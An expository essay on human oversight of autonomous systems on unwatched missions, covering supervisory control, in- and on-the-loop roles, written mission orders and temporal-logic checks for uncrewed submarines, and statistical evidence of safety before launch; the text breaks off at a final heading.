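# Human oversight of autonomous systems during a mission

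## What people can decide before launch and what they can only decide during the mission

People oversee an autonomous system to keep its risks within limits. They decide what it may do, watch it, step in when something goes wrong and correct it afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when the risks require it. Some autonomous systems run with nobody watching, either because nobody could or because the people responsible saw no need.

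The less people can intervene during a mission, the more they must decide before launch. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and keeps its distance on a motorway, but the driver must watch the road and be able to take over at once. If the car drifts towards a barrier, the driver turns the wheel. An uncrewed survey submarine dives for a day to map the seabed, and its operators on the ship can neither see what it is doing nor correct it, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. If it runs into a fishing net, its response depends on the instructions they wrote before the dive, or on whichever general rule covers the case if they wrote nothing about nets.

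Both machines are on a mission, a bounded task with a start, an end and stated limits. The driver is a live monitor, a person who watches the system while it runs and can intervene in time to change the outcome. An engineer who reads the submarine's log the next morning may learn a lot, but she isn't a live monitor because she can no longer affect the dive. An unwatched mission is one that the law or the system's design allows to run without a live monitor.

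The submarine carries a pre-launch specification instead of a monitor. This specification consists of the goals, procedures, rules and limits that people set before the system starts. It includes the operating limits, which are the places, times, weather and situations for which somebody has approved the system (for road vehicles, engineers call these the operational design domain). On-board checks, in software or hardware, detect a breach of the limits and trigger a fallback without a person. A fallback is the action that people planned for when the mission cannot safely continue. For example, a car stops, a submarine surfaces, a drone flies home, and some weapons destroy themselves. A specification can also contain escalation conditions, which are events at which the system must stop and ask a person. The submarine cannot ask anyone while it is under water, so it also needs a fallback for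 these events or an instruction to surface first.

### The supervisor's five functions

The usual starting point for dividing up a supervisor's work is a scheme by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1983 he chaired a US National Research Council workshop on supervisory control, the arrangement in which a person directs a computer and the computer directs the machine. In its strict form, the computer reads its own sensors and acts on new information with only "blanket authorization and adjustment" from the person. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes the person's part as a cycle of five steps.

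The supervisor plans, deciding what the computer should control and when to shut it down. She teaches the computer by programming the plan into it. (*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) uses the word "teach"; the workshop report uses "instructing".) She monitors the automatic operation and adjusts settings while it continues. She intervenes when necessary, interrupting the automatic control to end one task and start another or to handle an emergency. She learns from the run so that she can plan the next one better. Some lists include more than these five roles. Sheridan's own report separately lists discovering that the machine has failed or finished, and a version from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing problems. Both of these take place while the machine is running, when an unwatched mission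 has no one to do them.

Once the submarine is down, people are still responsible for planning, teaching and learning, but on-board checks take over monitoring and intervening, as far as the engineers foresaw the need. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, divide Sheridan's functions the same way, with planning and teaching before the run, monitoring and intervening during it, and learning after it. They add that monitoring is the hardest of the five to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. So without a live monitor, a mission loses a function that people often perform badly.

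Without live monitoring, operators lose two of the five supervisory functions, monitoring and intervening, and with them two of the three feedback loops in Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle. The shortest loop is within monitoring, where the supervisor sees a deviation and adjusts a setting. The intermediate loop leads from intervening back to instructing, when the supervisor stops the task and gives new commands. Only the longest loop remains, from learning back to planning, so operators can correct mistakes only between missions. A wrong depth limit, for example, stays in place until the mission ends. Sheridan allowed for delay and narrow bandwidth between supervisor and machine, but he mostly pictured the machines as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots".

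Before a run, people can do roughly the part of the supervisor's work that they can state as a condition and a response. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards, such as the insertion of boron rods, when an abnormality is extreme. The staff take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Extreme abnormalities are automated because they are comparatively easy to define and leave little time to respond, whereas a mild one can mean many things.

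The workshop's members believed that in nonroutine circumstances a human supervisor did far better than any computer-based optimal controller, partly because engineers could not quantify what good control would be in those circumstances. That comparison is forty years old, too old to rely on now, but the reason behind it has held up better. Operators cannot give a system a criterion that they cannot state. A modern system may learn one from examples instead, but then somebody has to find out before launch whether it learned the right one. If neither approach works, a person has to make the decision during the mission, or the system will make it by default.

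### Gates, switches and the timing of a correction

Writers on automation tend to describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", where the loop is the cycle in which a system senses, selects an action and carries it out. These terms don't specify what difference the person makes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead distinguishes the two roles by asking whether the process would produce its output if the person contributed nothing. If it would not, she is in the loop, and Baum and Laux compare her to a gate. If the system acts by default and she can still prevent or change the result, she is on the loop, and they compare her to a switch.

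The two can look almost alike from the operator's chair. On a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, level five is a computer that carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and level six is one that gives her a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. They are neighbours on the scale. Now suppose that the operator faints, or that the radio link drops. At level five nothing happens, and at level six the action goes through. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023), systems engineers at George Washington University, find both arrangements in a single weapon, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it proceeds unless the operator overrides it. (US military policy has its own definitions of autonomous weapons, which turn on who selects the target.)

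A mission beyond contact therefore cannot use gates unless the system can wait. Gates take time even when the link is good. Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* simulated a ground vehicle that leads troops through a mined area. When an AI system alone judged which stretches were clear, the crossing took 75.6 minutes on average, and the vehicle avoided every mine in 80 per cent of runs. When a person spent five minutes on each review of the AI's confidence and sent doubtful stretches back for analysis, the average rose to 101.8 minutes and the vehicle hit no mines. The simulation used assumed values for human speed and accuracy, so its results only illustrate the trade-off between time and safety.

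Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of correction by when a person can act. In synchronous correction, the familiar kind, someone watches in real time and can intervene at once. In asynchronous correction, someone reads the logs daily or weekly and changes how the system will behave from then on. The difference between these two is whether the review comes before the decisions take effect, so a weekly review counts as synchronous if an office releases a batch of automated decisions only afterwards. In anticipatory correction, a person sets the system's constraints and the limits of its authority before it operates, and does not watch the run.

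Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The manoeuvre is over before anyone could correct it, so the driver has no real-time control over it, even if she is watching the road. But anyone who can adjust the braking's sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within legal limits, exercises anticipatory control. The same car might ask the driver to confirm each lane change, which makes her a gate, and choose its route by default but let her override it, which makes her a switch. Calling the whole car "human in the loop" would therefore be meaningless. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, similarly argues that the phrase is ambiguous unless its user specifies which loop, since a loop can be anything from a strategic decision to a split-second operational task.

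Of the three timings, only synchronous oversight lets a person intervene in an individual decision. Someone who sets limits in advance or reviews logs influences the process that will produce many decisions, but cannot correct one that is going wrong now. People can therefore decide only during the mission whether a particular action should take effect in the circumstances. Baum and Laux point out that a live monitor who watches and lets everything pass still contributes something, since she would have stopped a faulty output had there been one.

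Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory control from design because it concerns a particular deployment of a system already in service and, most importantly, because people can inspect the results and revise the constraints. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is design. Setting the submarine's depth limit for tomorrow's dive is therefore anticipatory control, but choosing the strength of its hull is design. People would seem to have no anticipatory control over a machine that runs once and never reports back, however carefully its makers wrote the rules.

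Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of control counts as oversight. Gaube and colleagues include monitoring in their definition, and Baum and Laux call someone a human overseer only if that person is prepared, and in a position, to monitor and intervene. Baum and colleagues think that setting limits before each run and revising them afterwards qualifies, arguably even under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems in use. They call this anticipatory oversight and developed the idea for AI agents, for which it needs a fuller theory than it does for a submarine.

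### In, on, over and out of the loop

Singh and Szajnfarber studied the vocabulary by collecting systems, and found that engineers had used "human in the loop" for autonomous vehicles, missile defence and email filters. Their 2023 account distinguishes "in" from "on" much as Baum and Laux do. A person is in the loop if human involvement is strictly necessary to complete the task, and on the loop if they only supervise. *Preposition Salad* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) adds more prepositions. Baum and colleagues quote a description of "over the loop" as putting people "in a position of power with respect to system goals and constraints", and treat it as the same thing as anticipatory control. "Under the loop" means that the AI takes the supervisory role people usually have.

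Singh's thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, sorts the arrangements into three families by who starts the exchange. In oversight, the overseeing party chooses when to step in. In delegation, one party must actively hand a task to the other before the other acts. In teaming, both must act. Either a person or an AI can be the overseer or the delegate. Singh counts required approval as oversight, whereas Baum and Laux treat a person who must approve every action as part of the process, and as overseeing it only if she also does something further. Baum and Laux's view is better for unwatched missions, because their distinction depends on whether the system would act without her, which is what matters when the link is lost.

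The submarine can also be described as "out of the loop". *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses this term for an agent that acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance, and recommends the arrangement where regular communication is impossible. The same dive can be called "out of the loop" because nobody monitors the submarine during it, or "over the loop" because people wrote the rules beforehand and will rewrite them afterwards.

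### Why nobody is watching

A mission can lack a live monitor for different reasons, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

Sometimes live monitoring is impossible. Operators can't communicate with the submarine while it is submerged, and emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to monitor. Requiring live monitoring in such cases means forbidding the mission. That may be the right decision, but people who impose the requirement should recognize that they are making it. Whether monitoring is possible also depends on the mission plan. A cable to the ship would restore contact with the submarine but limit its range, while surfacing every few hours would let operators contact it each time.

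In other cases, monitoring is possible but not required. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She could review every reply before it goes out, but that would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Unlike the submarine's operators, people who choose not to monitor in such cases have to justify that choice, and they can reverse it if the agent performs badly.

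In the remaining case, the design or the law requires monitoring, but the person responsible doesn't do it. A driver looks at her phone, or an official who must approve every decision clicks "approve" without reading. The official is still a gate, since nothing proceeds without her click, but Baum and Laux deny that she oversees anything. Singh and Szajnfarber cite research and real cases suggesting that people may be unable to perform the role as its designers expect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) traces many failures of such arrangements to technical design choices outside the person's control, and warns against making that person a scapegoat. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

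Neglected monitoring is the most dangerous of these situations, because the designers were counting on the missing person. The submarine's engineers knew that nobody would be there, so they had every reason to write rules and build fallbacks for the hard cases. The engineers of a driver-assistance system could leave those cases to the driver. If she falls asleep, the car may not be prepared to handle them without her.

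## Writing the goals, procedures and rules of a mission

When nobody will watch a vehicle during its mission, the people responsible for it have to put everything they want to tell it into its orders. Navies have long given written orders to submarine commanders, who may be out of contact for much of a voyage. Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee, of the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, adapted such orders for uncrewed submarines and described the method in the *IEEE Journal of Oceanic Engineering* in 2018. They claim that a vehicle with well-written orders can act ethically without being able to reason about ethics.

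In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Brutzman, Davis and colleagues describe how their software copies the division of labour on a crewed vessel. The execution level moves the rudders and diving planes, as junior crew members would. The tactical level does the work of the officers on watch, combining those movements into behaviours such as searching an area or avoiding an obstacle. The strategic level acts as the commanding officer. It starts a task, waits for the tactical level to report how it ended, and selects the next one. It does not track position or continuous time, so its part of the orders can be short enough for a person to read in full.

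### Tasks and their exits

Operators write the tasks in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a text format that both people and software can read. In 2013 it had twelve kinds of strategic goal, including search, patrol, rendezvous, environmental sampling, jamming and attack. Operators add details such as the boundaries of an area, and the tactical level works out a course.

The group's standing example is a mission to search one area, take a sample there, search another area and meet a second vehicle. Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012), in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, wrote it first as orders for a crewed submarine and then drew the orders as a flow diagram. Each task had two exits, one for success and one for failure. They then added rules for cases in which the vehicle could not ethically continue, and the group later made this a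 third exit in its own right. The orders must give a next step for every exit, because the vehicle can't fall back on its own judgment as a crew would, or count on reaching a superior. With the 2012 rules included, the mission looks like this:

| Task | If it succeeds | If it fails | If a constraint blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Take a sample (2) | Search area B (3) | Rendezvous (4) |
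| 2. Take a sample in area A | Search area B (3) | Return to base (5) | Abort |
| 3. Search area B | Rendezvous (4) | Rendezvous (4) | Abort |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in area C | Return to base (5) | Return to base (5) | Abort |
| 5. Return to base | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

If everything works, the vehicle searches area A, takes its sample, searches area B, meets the other vehicle and goes home. If the search of area A fails, it skips the sampling and goes straight to area B. If a constraint stops the search of area A, perhaps because ships are too close, it skips both the sampling and area B and heads for the rendezvous. If it tries to take the sample and fails, it goes home at once. After searching area B, it goes to the rendezvous whether or not the search succeeded, and it then goes home whether or not the other vehicle turned up. If a constraint stops the sampling, the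 second search or the rendezvous, the mission is aborted. The mission is complete when the vehicle arrives home, and it is aborted if the vehicle can't get there or a constraint stops it on the way.

The exits are useful only if everybody agrees on what they mean, but the written orders do not define a successful search. A vehicle that covers all of area A and finds nothing could be judged to have succeeded, and take a sample, or to have failed, and leave. AVCL allows a more exact standard. The Naval Postgraduate School's *AUV Workbench Mission Report* (2012), a printout of this mission from the school's simulation software, sets a required detection probability of 0.8 for the first search. A search that just meets this standard still has a one-in-five chance of missing an object that is there.

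The constraint exit is even vaguer. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) uses it for a breach of the rules, a task that has run out of time, and an outcome the vehicle cannot determine. In 2012 the group had treated running out of time as a failure. A vehicle that runs out of time in area A therefore continues to area B under the older convention but goes to the rendezvous under the newer one.

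### Constraints and the ontology check

Next the operator attaches constraints to the tasks. Some require permission, such as clearance to enter an area during a certain period. Others are restrictions, such as a minimum distance from shipping. A third kind requires a person to step in. The Naval Postgraduate School's *element Goals*, part of the AVCL documentation, describes a setting called "alert", which makes the vehicle travel to its operating area and wait for an order before starting the task. This setting is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and a vehicle out of contact would wait there until another rule ended the task.

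*Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles* (Davis, Brutzman and colleagues, 2016) attaches seven constraints to the example. Throughout the mission, the vehicle must navigate accurately enough, have all its safety equipment fully working, and be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres. During the first four tasks, it must keep at least 1,000 metres away from any vessel it detects, and must either stay 1,000 metres clear of shipping lanes or remain at least 20 metres deep. All mission systems must work during the searches and the sampling. On the way home, the vehicle must stay at least 20 metres deep.

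Before approving the orders, the operator checks them against an ontology, which in computing is a formal list of the kinds of thing in some domain and the relations that can hold between them. The group's ontology contains missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. A mission must start with exactly one goal, every other goal must be reachable from it, and no goal may lead back to itself. Each exit may have at most one next step. A vehicle qualifies for a mission only if it has the capability for every goal and can recognise an impending breach of every constraint. Standard reasoning software applies most of these rules automatically, so it can reject a sampling mission for a vehicle that has no sampler. (The ban on loops needed separate code, because the ontology language could not express it.)

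This check doesn't fully ensure that orders are complete, although the group presents it that way. "At most one next step" allows an exit with none. Ontology software also generally treats a missing statement as unknown, so an omission doesn't count as an error unless somebody writes a further check for it. In AVCL, the success and failure exits are optional, and the documentation defines a missing exit as "mission complete". If an operator forgets to say what should happen after a failed search, the mission ends there and counts as finished. The ontology also relies on planners to enter what the vehicle can do and recognise, and the software checks the orders against those entries, whether or not they are true.

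### Rehearsing every run

The mathematics behind the strategic level is simple. A finite state machine has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. The group's version, which they call a mission execution automaton, has one state for each task and two end states, "mission complete" and "mission abort". Its inputs are the three reports: success, failure and constraint. If *Q* is the set of all states, *F* the end states and *R* the reports, the orders amount to a function

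δ: (*Q* \ *F*) × *R* → *Q*

This means that δ gives the next state for any task that is not an end state and any report about that task. The example has five tasks and three reports, so δ has fifteen values, which are the fifteen exits in the table above. Because δ must have a value for every input, the mathematical definition rules out the missing exits that AVCL and the ontology allow.

The reports come from what the group calls an external agent, which is the rest of the vehicle during a mission but can also be a simulation or a person at a keyboard. A mission specialist can therefore rehearse the mission by playing the vehicle. The program displays a command to search area A, she enters yes or no to report whether the search succeeded, and the program displays the next command. The group describes its invention as a generalisation of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model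 of a computer, because the automaton becomes one if the external agent is a tape recorder.

Without constraints, the example has only six possible runs. The vehicle skips the sampling, fails at it or gets its sample, and in each case it either reaches base or does not. The results of the second search and the rendezvous don't affect the route, so they don't need separate tests. Testing every run is possible only if no task leads back to an earlier one, because a loop would allow an unlimited number of runs. The group accepts loops inside a task, such as a search that keeps moving to the next patch of seabed, but puts a time limit on them.

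The rehearsal led Brutzman and colleagues to ask why a vehicle that failed to get a sample in area A should go home when it could try area B. They also asked why a vehicle that already had a sample should carry on, if the sample was the purpose of the mission. The program followed the orders correctly, so testing it could not settle whether the orders were a mistake. They concluded that only a higher authority could answer. This is the right answer for an unwatched mission as long as somebody asks that authority before launch, although it seems to merely restate the problem.

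The group wants one person to be legally accountable for the orders, and considers this reasonable only if three requirements are met. First, the operator must understand the orders well enough to know that the vehicle will go from task to task as she intends in all foreseeable circumstances. Second, nothing may change the meaning of the orders between her approval and their execution, so it isn't enough for her to understand a version that somebody later translates into commands. Third, the orders may contain only tasks that people trust this particular vehicle to perform, and the vehicle must detect when it cannot finish a task or is about to break a constraint. Whether that trust is justified depends on evidence gathered separately.

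### The same rules in temporal logic

A flow diagram specifies what the vehicle does next, whereas temporal logic specifies what must be true over the course of the mission and leaves open how the vehicle achieves it. The version roboticists use most, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds a few operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). G *p* means that *p* is true at every step, F *p* means that *p* is true now or at some later step, and *p* U *q* means that *q* must eventually become true and *p* stays true until it does.

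Two common mission rules are then very short:

- "Always stay inside the zone": G *inside*
- "Eventually reach the rendezvous": F *rendezvous*

"If contact is lost for T minutes, surface" is harder, because LTL has an order of steps but no clock. Engineers can let a timer on the vehicle produce a signal after T minutes and write G (*timeout* → F *surfaced*). Unfortunately, a vehicle that surfaces a week later also satisfies this formula. Metric temporal logic, an extension with time intervals, allows a deadline:

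G (G<sub>[0,T]</sub> ¬*contact* → F<sub>[T,T+d]</sub> *surfaced*)

If the vehicle has no contact for *T* minutes at any point in the mission, it must be at the surface at some moment during the next *d* minutes. The English rule did not include *d*, so whoever writes the formula has to ask for it. The formula also shows that the rule would limit every dive by a survey submarine to about *T* minutes, plus the time allowed for surfacing, because the submarine has no contact while submerged.

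Errors in formulas can be hard to see. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should visit the kitchen and the office in order. An expert might write F (*kitchen* ∧ F *office*), which means that the robot eventually reaches the kitchen and, after that, the office. But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. To exclude that run, the expert must add (¬*office*) U *kitchen*, which keeps the robot out of the office until it reaches the kitchen. The operator of the search mission would face the same problem if she wanted area A searched before area B.

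Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and distilled them into 22 patterns, each with a ready-made formula, so that people don't have to solve such problems afresh each time. They include patterns for visiting places in various orders, patrolling, avoiding places and reacting to events. The researchers then tried the patterns on requirements from other sources. They gathered 441 requirements in ordinary language, nearly all from software that robot developers use, and found that most were ambiguous. The patterns could express 1,154 (92 per cent) of 1,251 missions already written in temporal logic. This is good coverage, but it measures only whether the patterns can reproduce what specialists wrote, which may itself have been wrong.

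Ready-made patterns also fail to cover some simple rules. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) builds on the same 22 patterns to turn instructions into formulas. For one of its robots, four of the reference formulas match no pattern in its catalogue, including a rule that the robot must never pick up a certain bottle in a certain house. A separate translator handles formulas that no pattern covers.

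Once the rules are written in logic, a program called a model checker can check them against a model of the mission. For each formula, it either proves that every run the model allows satisfies the formula or produces a run that does not. The search mission is small enough to check by hand. Its diagram has no loops, so "The mission eventually ends" holds in every run, provided that every task has a time limit. "The vehicle eventually receives the order to return to base" holds in all six runs of the version without constraints.

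Under the 2012 constraints, the mission has 18 possible runs, and six of them lack the order to return. In these six, a constraint blocks the sampling, the second search or the rendezvous, and the mission goes straight to "abort". The orders don't specify what a vehicle does after an abort. It might have a separate routine for getting home, or it might drift. In a later version of the mission, the group sends the vehicle home if the rendezvous is blocked, which removes some of these runs.

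A checker can also show that no run satisfies all the rules at once, as when the rendezvous lies outside the zone that the vehicle must never leave. It cannot prove that the model is accurate. If the model contains a sonar that detects every ship within 5,000 metres, the proof holds only for a vehicle with such a sonar.

### How written orders fail

The most familiar failure is a missing case, like the survey submarine's fishing net. The search mission also has one: the written constraints of 2012 cover both searches, the rendezvous and the return, but not the sampling. The program aborts the mission if the vehicle cannot ethically take a sample, a decision that is not in the written orders. The result here is cautious, but it would be less cautious if someone had forgotten an exit in an AVCL file and the mission counted as complete.

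Rules can also conflict, even when each is sensible. For example, one constraint requires all safety equipment to be fully functional throughout the mission. If an emergency beacon fails during the first search, the vehicle stops searching and turns to the rendezvous, but the constraint applies there as well, so the mission aborts. In the later version of the orders, the vehicle would move on to the return journey, which the constraint also forbids. The safety rule thus leaves the vehicle at sea without an order to come home, because of a fault that may not affect its ability to return.

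The 20-metre rule for the return journey causes a similar problem. An underwater vehicle's position estimate drifts, and a common way to correct it is to surface for a satellite fix. If the estimate becomes too inaccurate on the way home, the vehicle has to surface to satisfy one constraint and stay down to satisfy another. Read literally, the depth rule would also keep it from surfacing for recovery. None of the ontology's rules would catch this, since they check whether the vehicle can recognise a breach of each constraint, and it can. A model checker could catch it, but only if the model included drift and surfacing.

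Some rules contain terms that the vehicle's sensors cannot recognise. Brutzman and colleagues require every constraint to be a question whose yes-or-no answer can be determined. Limits on depth and distance meet this standard easily. But in the 2012 rehearsals, a person typed the answer to the question "Ethical execution possible?" The researchers conceded that software could not yet be expected to answer it as well as she could.

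In 2016, Davis and colleagues listed the constraints that AVCL could define and their simulator could test. These included avoidance areas, depth limits and time limits. The rules of the road at sea did not work yet, because a vehicle would need a model of its sensors and a route planner that could apply the rules. Telling friend from foe, judging whether another vessel had hostile intent, and responding to a threat in proportion did not work yet either. The requirement for human permission was also unfinished, although they thought they could add it through messages. Many of the missing constraints required the vehicle to interpret what other people were doing, whereas those that worked mostly relied on measurement.

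Finally, the orders may not express what their author meant, or the program may not follow the orders. The search mission is a useful example because its authors checked it with unusual care. They examined all 19 possible runs they reported for the version with constraints, and agreed that the constraints were correctly in place. Yet the written rules and the printed program allow only 18 runs. Under the rules, a vehicle that may not search area A goes to the rendezvous, and the mission can then end in four ways. In their printed sample run, the vehicle goes to area B instead, and the mission can then end in five ways. That extra run accounts for the difference, so they probably tested a program that broke their own rule. In 2013 they reprinted the rule and the run that contradicts it, one above the other.

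The AVCL version of the mission has a different discrepancy. In the Naval Postgraduate School's December 2012 printout, a vehicle goes to the rendezvous only if its second search fails. If the search succeeds, it goes straight to the recovery point. The written orders require the rendezvous in both cases, so a second vehicle following them would wait there for a partner that had already gone to the recovery point. The ontology check would accept either version because both are well formed.

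These errors occurred in demonstrations and harmed nobody, but the mission had only five tasks and the people who invented the method were watching. The requirement of unchanged orders is meant to prevent such errors. Exhaustive testing lists everything the program can do, but somebody still has to compare each line with what she wanted, and people overlook things in lists. A model checker that compared the runs with the rule would have exposed the detour to area B immediately.

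### Whether good orders make machine ethics unnecessary

Researchers in machine ethics try to give machines some ability to reason morally. The most ambitious proposal that Brutzman and colleagues discuss is an armed robot with computational models of moral reasoning and an artificial counterpart of guilt, which would moderate its use of force. They consider this speculative and unnecessary. In their view, people make the ethical decisions when they define the tasks and constraints, and the vehicle only has to carry out the tasks within those constraints.

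The best reason to agree is that people can predict what such a vehicle will do. The group had tried the alternative in the 1990s with Phoenix, an experimental submarine that derived its actions from general rules and facts. All its missions in the water succeeded, but nobody could test in advance every conclusion it might reach. With a finite diagram, the operator can go through every sequence of tasks before she accepts responsibility. If a machine worked out its own ethics, she would be responsible for conclusions she had never seen.

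The group's argument from military practice is weaker. They infer that robots can handle moral challenges by following orders and rules of engagement because human units do. But soldiers and sailors understand the purpose of their orders, fill gaps in them, and question instructions that make no sense. Davis and colleagues themselves warn operators not to expect human reasoning or common sense from a robot. The fact that a set of orders works for a crew is therefore little evidence that it will work for a machine, which is why the method has to spell out so many exits.

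The method also depends on the vehicle's reports being true. The group is willing to use AI inside individual tasks because the orders cover success, failure and breach of a constraint. They don't cover a vehicle that mistakenly reports success. If the vehicle mistakes a dive boat for a buoy, it reports no breach and carries on, and the strategic level has no other source of information. Better orders can't catch such errors, though on-board checks can catch some of them.

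How much this matters depends on where the vehicle goes. Brutzman and colleagues argue that the underwater environment is relatively free of moral hazards: charts show most seabed structures, trawlers and dive operations are easy to locate, and little else is at risk apart from an occasional whale or drift net. This is a reasonable case for starting at sea, but it also means that we could infer little from success there about operating on a city street. There is also little evidence of success so far. The group tested missions with success and failure exits in Monterey Bay, but tested the ethical constraints in simulation, and in 2016 it still planned to add constraints to AVCL and the simulator. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a later report by the school for the missile maker Raytheon, describes how researchers write orders, check their logic and simulate them, repeating the cycle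 until the orders are ready.

For hard cases, the group has the vehicle abort and return to base or refer the decision to a commander. Their example is an enemy submarine that flees into a protected marine area, where the pursuer may not be allowed to follow. This is an escalation condition with a fallback, and the vehicle needs no moral reasoning on board as long as it recognises the hard case and can safely stop. It can safely stop in many survey missions because an unfinished map harms nobody.

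Stopping can also do harm. *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) gives orders for an uncrewed craft that searches for a sailor in the water. If the craft meets an unexpected problem, it halts and awaits further orders. That is acceptable because the craft supplements a rescue that a ship's crew is carrying out at the same time. If it were searching alone and out of contact, halting would mean abandoning the sailor, so its orders would have to specify in advance which risks it should take to continue.

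## Evidence needed before an unwatched launch

The people who approve an unwatched launch need to know how often the vehicle will fail and what will happen when it does, because even well-written orders are useless if the vehicle cannot carry them out.

### Safety within stated limits

Owners can test a claim that their survey submarine is safe only if the claim states where the submarine will dive and what it will do there. A hundred successful dives over flat sand in a sheltered bay are weak evidence that it can dive safely among wrecks in a strong current. Once the owners write down the operating limits, they can make a testable claim, for example that the submarine will fail to return from fewer than one in 100 dives in this bay, at depths of less than 200 metres, between April and October. The limits also determine which dives count as evidence and when that evidence stops applying.

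On the scale of autonomy in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), a system has "high autonomy" if it can perform all its planned functions in certain circumstances, such as within a certain area, and the operator can safely leave it alone there. The paper also describes a trade-off between how much a system is given to do and how much of that it can do alone, since a broader job may include tasks that it cannot manage without help.

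In their 2018 paper *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues repeat a warning that a system's safety analysis is likely to break down completely if people use the system in a way its designer did not anticipate. They also stress that certification, in which an independent body checks a system against the regulations, is a legal assessment and not a scientific one. A certificate means that the system is legally safe enough and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The acceptable risk depends on the consequences of failure. A survey team might accept losing one submarine in 100 dives, but nobody would accept a bus that killed a passenger on one trip in 100. Teams that work under ice estimate the probability of losing a submarine before they launch it.

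### What a clean record shows

Suppose that the submarine has completed *n* dives without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each dive, and one dive has no effect on the next, the probability of *n* clean dives in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A large *p* would make such a record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians set the upper bound at the value of *p* that would produce the record only 5 per cent of the time:

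(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* missions without a failure. After 300 dives without a failure, the bound is about one in 100. A submarine that fails once in 100 dives on average would have a 4.9 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure, and one that fails once in 200 would have a 22 per cent chance. The owners can't conclude that their submarines never fail, and they should be prepared to lose as many as three in the next 300 dives. If one of the test dives had failed, they would have needed about 470 dives to support the same bound.

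Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing such trials, advises them to consider how thoroughly anyone looked for the effect. This matters for vehicles too, because a submarine that strays into a forbidden area and comes back undamaged counts as a success unless somebody checks its track.

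The rule becomes discouraging when failures have to be very rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its developers would need about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so developers can demonstrate acceptable rates much sooner:

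| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than this, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car's rate is 20 per cent lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

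The 275 million miles are a minimum, because that figure assumes no deaths during the test. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting that far without killing anyone. A car ten times as safe would pass about three times in four. If a car were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing the difference would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for their fleet. Driverless fleets now in service add to their crash records every day, but only because they were released before there was evidence on this scale.

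Test miles also differ from unwatched miles because a test car nearly always carries a trained driver, who takes over when a crash seems imminent. A clean record is therefore partly due to the driver. Developers try to work out afterwards what the car would have done without her, and the record's value as evidence for a driverless car depends on how well they do this. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, that a fall in takeovers helps developers plan but cannot by itself support a claim of safety.

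### Starting from what engineers already know

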